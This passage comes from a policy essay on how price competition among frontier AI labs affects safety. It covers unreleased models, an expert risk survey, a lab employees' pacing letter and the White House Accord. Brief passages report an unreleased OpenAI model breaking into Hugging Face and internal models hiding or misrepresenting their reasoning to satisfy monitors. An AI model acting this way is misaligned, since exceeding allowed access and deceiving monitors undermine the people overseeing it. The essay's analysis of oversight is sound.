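By November the gap seems to have been wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but published results support it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

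The sources describe companies struggling to make their strongest models safe enough to sell, but Alderson predicts that developers will also restrict their best models for commercial reasons. Customers might get access only through a managed platform, which would make it harder to switch to a competitor's model or distill the developer's own. How a company uses an unreleased model is therefore better evidence of its motives than the fact that it hasn't released it. Anthropic used Model 2 heavily and did not slow its AI development in general, so keeping that model private was not a pause in the race.

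### Outside oversight of models that nobody sells

Outsiders learn much of what they know about a model from its release, when developers publish test results, customers find faults, and independent testers compare it with its rivals. A model kept inside the company does not get most of this scrutiny but can still cause harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

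Public comparisons also make the market look more equal than it is, because they leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leader's private model is three months ahead of its public one, the best open-weight models are about seven months behind the private model. Hidden progress of this kind makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

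Access to a private model would not be enough to assess it reliably. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Mills' sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Outside assessors would therefore also need records of how employees use a model and what it does when it works alone.

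For now, outside assessors' access depends largely on the developers' consent. OpenAI set up its pilot with them voluntarily, and Anthropic says it will accept similar ones. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

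Computing power is harder to hide than a model. The difference between how much a developer buys and how much its customers use sets a rough upper limit on its in-house research. Outsiders could estimate this for Anthropic only because the company disclosed its accounts to sell shares to the public, and even then the estimate varied by a factor of two depending on which costs were counted as serving customers.

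## Judgments of experts and insiders, and the rules they propose

In late 2025, researchers collected the judgments of 272 people who build or study AI. Such people can offer reasons for AI developers' spending, which company accounts report but rarely explain.

### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them. They came from 37 countries, though 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

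The researchers invited 826 people directly or on other participants' recommendations, and 163 took part. The other 109 participants came through a public sign-up form or professional contacts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

The experts rated 24 risks, but each rated only those in their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. One risk, "competitive dynamics", was that companies or countries racing for an advantage would release unsafe AI systems. Its average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts saw a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before, and a 7 percent chance with practical, cost-effective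 precautions.

Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the experts were not estimating the chance of human extinction. They gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, perhaps because they were reluctant to use very low numbers. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did.

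The experts agreed most about who should act. For nearly every risk, the median expert rated the responsibility of general-purpose model developers at 4 or 5 out of 5, and governments and regulators received similar ratings. Most of the ratings for developers met a strict test of consensus, which required at least 90 percent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to match it. The study did not apply this test to severity, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was.

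The surveyed experts were about as worried about too little competition. They rated the concentration of power in a few organizations 3.47 for severity and gave it an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, or 11 percent with precautions. Commoditization would probably reduce that concentration even if it made competition fiercer, so the survey doesn't show whether the experts would welcome commoditization.

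### What insiders say about commercial pressure

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, including Amodei's, all from people working for companies that build frontier models. The blogger Willison (2026) later counted 1,324.

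Many of the letter's signers probably own shares in their employers, so a slowdown could cost them money. That makes the letter more credible than a similar one from people with nothing to lose. But it asked only for tools that could slow development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signing it did not commit any company to delay a model.

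OpenAI backed the letter as a company, but its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more urgent after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, saying that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. OpenAI would lose customers by slowing down alone, so it has a commercial reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

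Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, blames commercial pressure more directly. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks worse (Amodei, September 2026).

Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best when the careful company is in the lead. Commoditization could therefore weaken it by leaving no company clearly ahead.

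Anthropic was selling shares to the public when the November essay appeared, and a reputation for caution may help it attract staff and customers. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The limited release of Mythos Preview is one example that outsiders can check.

This testimony is better evidence of what people in the industry worry about than of what causes developers to cut safety effort. The experts answered before the price war of 2026, and the employees signed their letter two months before its deepest price cuts. None of these statements describes a company canceling a safety project because prices had fallen. An insider's firsthand account of such a decision could be much stronger evidence than a general warning about competition.

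The experts' opinions are also not independent of the research on racing. Saeri and colleagues cite *Racing to the Precipice* when they explain why developers neglect precautions. Their co-authors, many of whom were also on the panel, include Han, who helped design the race experiment, and Trout, who reviewed the economics of insurance. Agreement between the panel and that research is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

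### Would more competition make AI safer?

Vox's July 2026 article *AI could end up too cheap to control* says that high costs were supposed to protect the leading developers from competition, because few investors would fund a newcomer to match the spending of Anthropic or OpenAI. The article argues that cheap Chinese models have made this protection look weak and could turn frontier AI into a low-profit business. It discloses that Vox Media has a partnership with OpenAI.

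The same costs make regulation easier. If only five companies can build a dangerous model, a government can inspect them all, but inspectors will probably miss some if fifty can build one or anyone can download one, and a company that dislikes the rules can move to another country. So cheap AI is harder to control even if every large developer behaves well. This argument depends on the cost of reaching dangerous capabilities, which may not fall as fast as the price of using AI for ordinary office work.

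Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues the opposite in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026). He says a company without serious rivals has little reason to improve its product. His main example is Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph business. In 1883 it charged 38 cents for ten words, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England. Frazier also warns that strict regulation can protect established companies from newcomers with safer methods. He has positions at the Abundance Institute and the Cato Institute, which generally favor lighter regulation.

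Frazier thinks competition makes AI safer if customers understand the risks and can choose among models that differ in safety, price and capability. A large company would then prefer the safer of two equally capable models. He suggests that businesses may already be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than comparable versions of ChatGPT for this reason.

Frazier's argument covers only protections that customers want and can check, and his telegraph example concerns price rather than safety. He also uses the drug industry to show how regulation blocks competition, but generic injectables suggest that competition can reduce quality when buyers can't see the difference. He concedes that more companies at the frontier may make a loss of control or the theft of a model more likely.

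One of his proposals could help no matter which side is right. He wants governments to support shared research that competing developers may be unable to afford on their own, on problems such as alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

### Matching rules to effects

Critics of self-regulation often ask for several remedies at once. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, for example, called for legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). These remedies address different effects of commoditization. The table compares Amodei's proposals with the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 2026.

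| Effect | Rules that address it | Amodei's proposals | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget effect | Minimum standards and liability | Required risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside companies | Voluntary controls and audits |
| Prize effect | Common limits on pace | Limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower frontier | None |
| Market-share effect | Rules for open-weight and foreign developers | Coordination with China and action against large-scale distillation | None |

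Minimum standards prevent a developer from saving money by skipping required safety work. Because its competitors must pay for the same work, companies can pass some of the cost on to customers. A filter that costs 4 cents per dollar of sales puts a company at much less of a disadvantage if every other seller has to use it too. Liability makes skipping precautions more expensive, at least for damage the company could pay for. Saeri and colleagues also list compulsory insurance as a possible remedy.

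Standards can also favor large companies over small ones. A rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate but about 6 percent of MiniMax's. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who made his career as a technology investor, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

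In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that the US government met the largest AI companies in August and agreed on a voluntary framework that it kept private. This gave smaller developers another reason to suspect that the government listens mainly to the leading companies.

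Sacks' charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation while denying that it ever wanted to ban open-weight models. Less distillation would let Anthropic charge a premium for longer, so this request closely matches its commercial interest.

Limits on pace could instead cost Anthropic money. Amodei suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If imitators take as long as before to catch up, slower progress shrinks a leader's premium, so a slowdown could speed up commoditization. Minimum standards would then matter more because the leaders would have less money for safety.

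A common limit addresses the prize effect because no developer falls behind its rivals by obeying it. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rival and has to wait 90 days. It keeps its lead if the rival must also wait 90 days when it reaches the same point, but loses it if the rival is exempt. In Gan's model, developers gain from a common delay that none of them would accept alone.

Amodei wants democratic governments to set the pace of AI development together and to coordinate with China on safety, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He rejects a pause as impractical and undesirable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes an international halt to dangerous advances that would leave people free to use current, safe applications. They work for the Machine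 Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with no commercial models to protect. Their proposal would do more to reduce the reward for winning the race, but it requires much more trust between governments.

Rules for open-weight and foreign developers address the market-share effect. If the United States regulated only its own closed developers, the cost of compliance would give customers another reason to use cheaper models from other developers. A government could apply the same rules to every model that companies sell or host in its country, including downloaded ones. It would be practical to enforce these rules through cloud providers, which already know who pays for the computers. The rules could not cover models that people run privately, so the most dangerous open-weight models would still need testing before release.

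### The White House Accord

On 29 September, a week after OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use,
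- an internal team that checks whether the controls work,
- an independent outside auditor, and
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord could make it harder for a company to hide cuts to its safety work, because an auditor may notice that the company has stopped running a filter it promised. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so the accord does not by itself give customers the information they need to reward a careful developer. The accord also sets no minimum for safety spending and no limit on how fast a company may develop AI.

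Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding". He also said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. A company might gladly expose a rival's failures, but it might also keep quiet about them to avoid scrutiny of its own. The accord creates no legal requirements, although according to its text it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

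A law to slow frontier AI development looked unlikely that day. Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth and described a race with China in which there was no "second place". Altman said on television that OpenAI was already pacing itself, and that this sometimes meant not training a model. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before, less than a week after it cut prices.

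The accord also lacks the signatures of Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose cheap models may attract customers from the companies that signed. All four got low grades from the Future of Life Institute.
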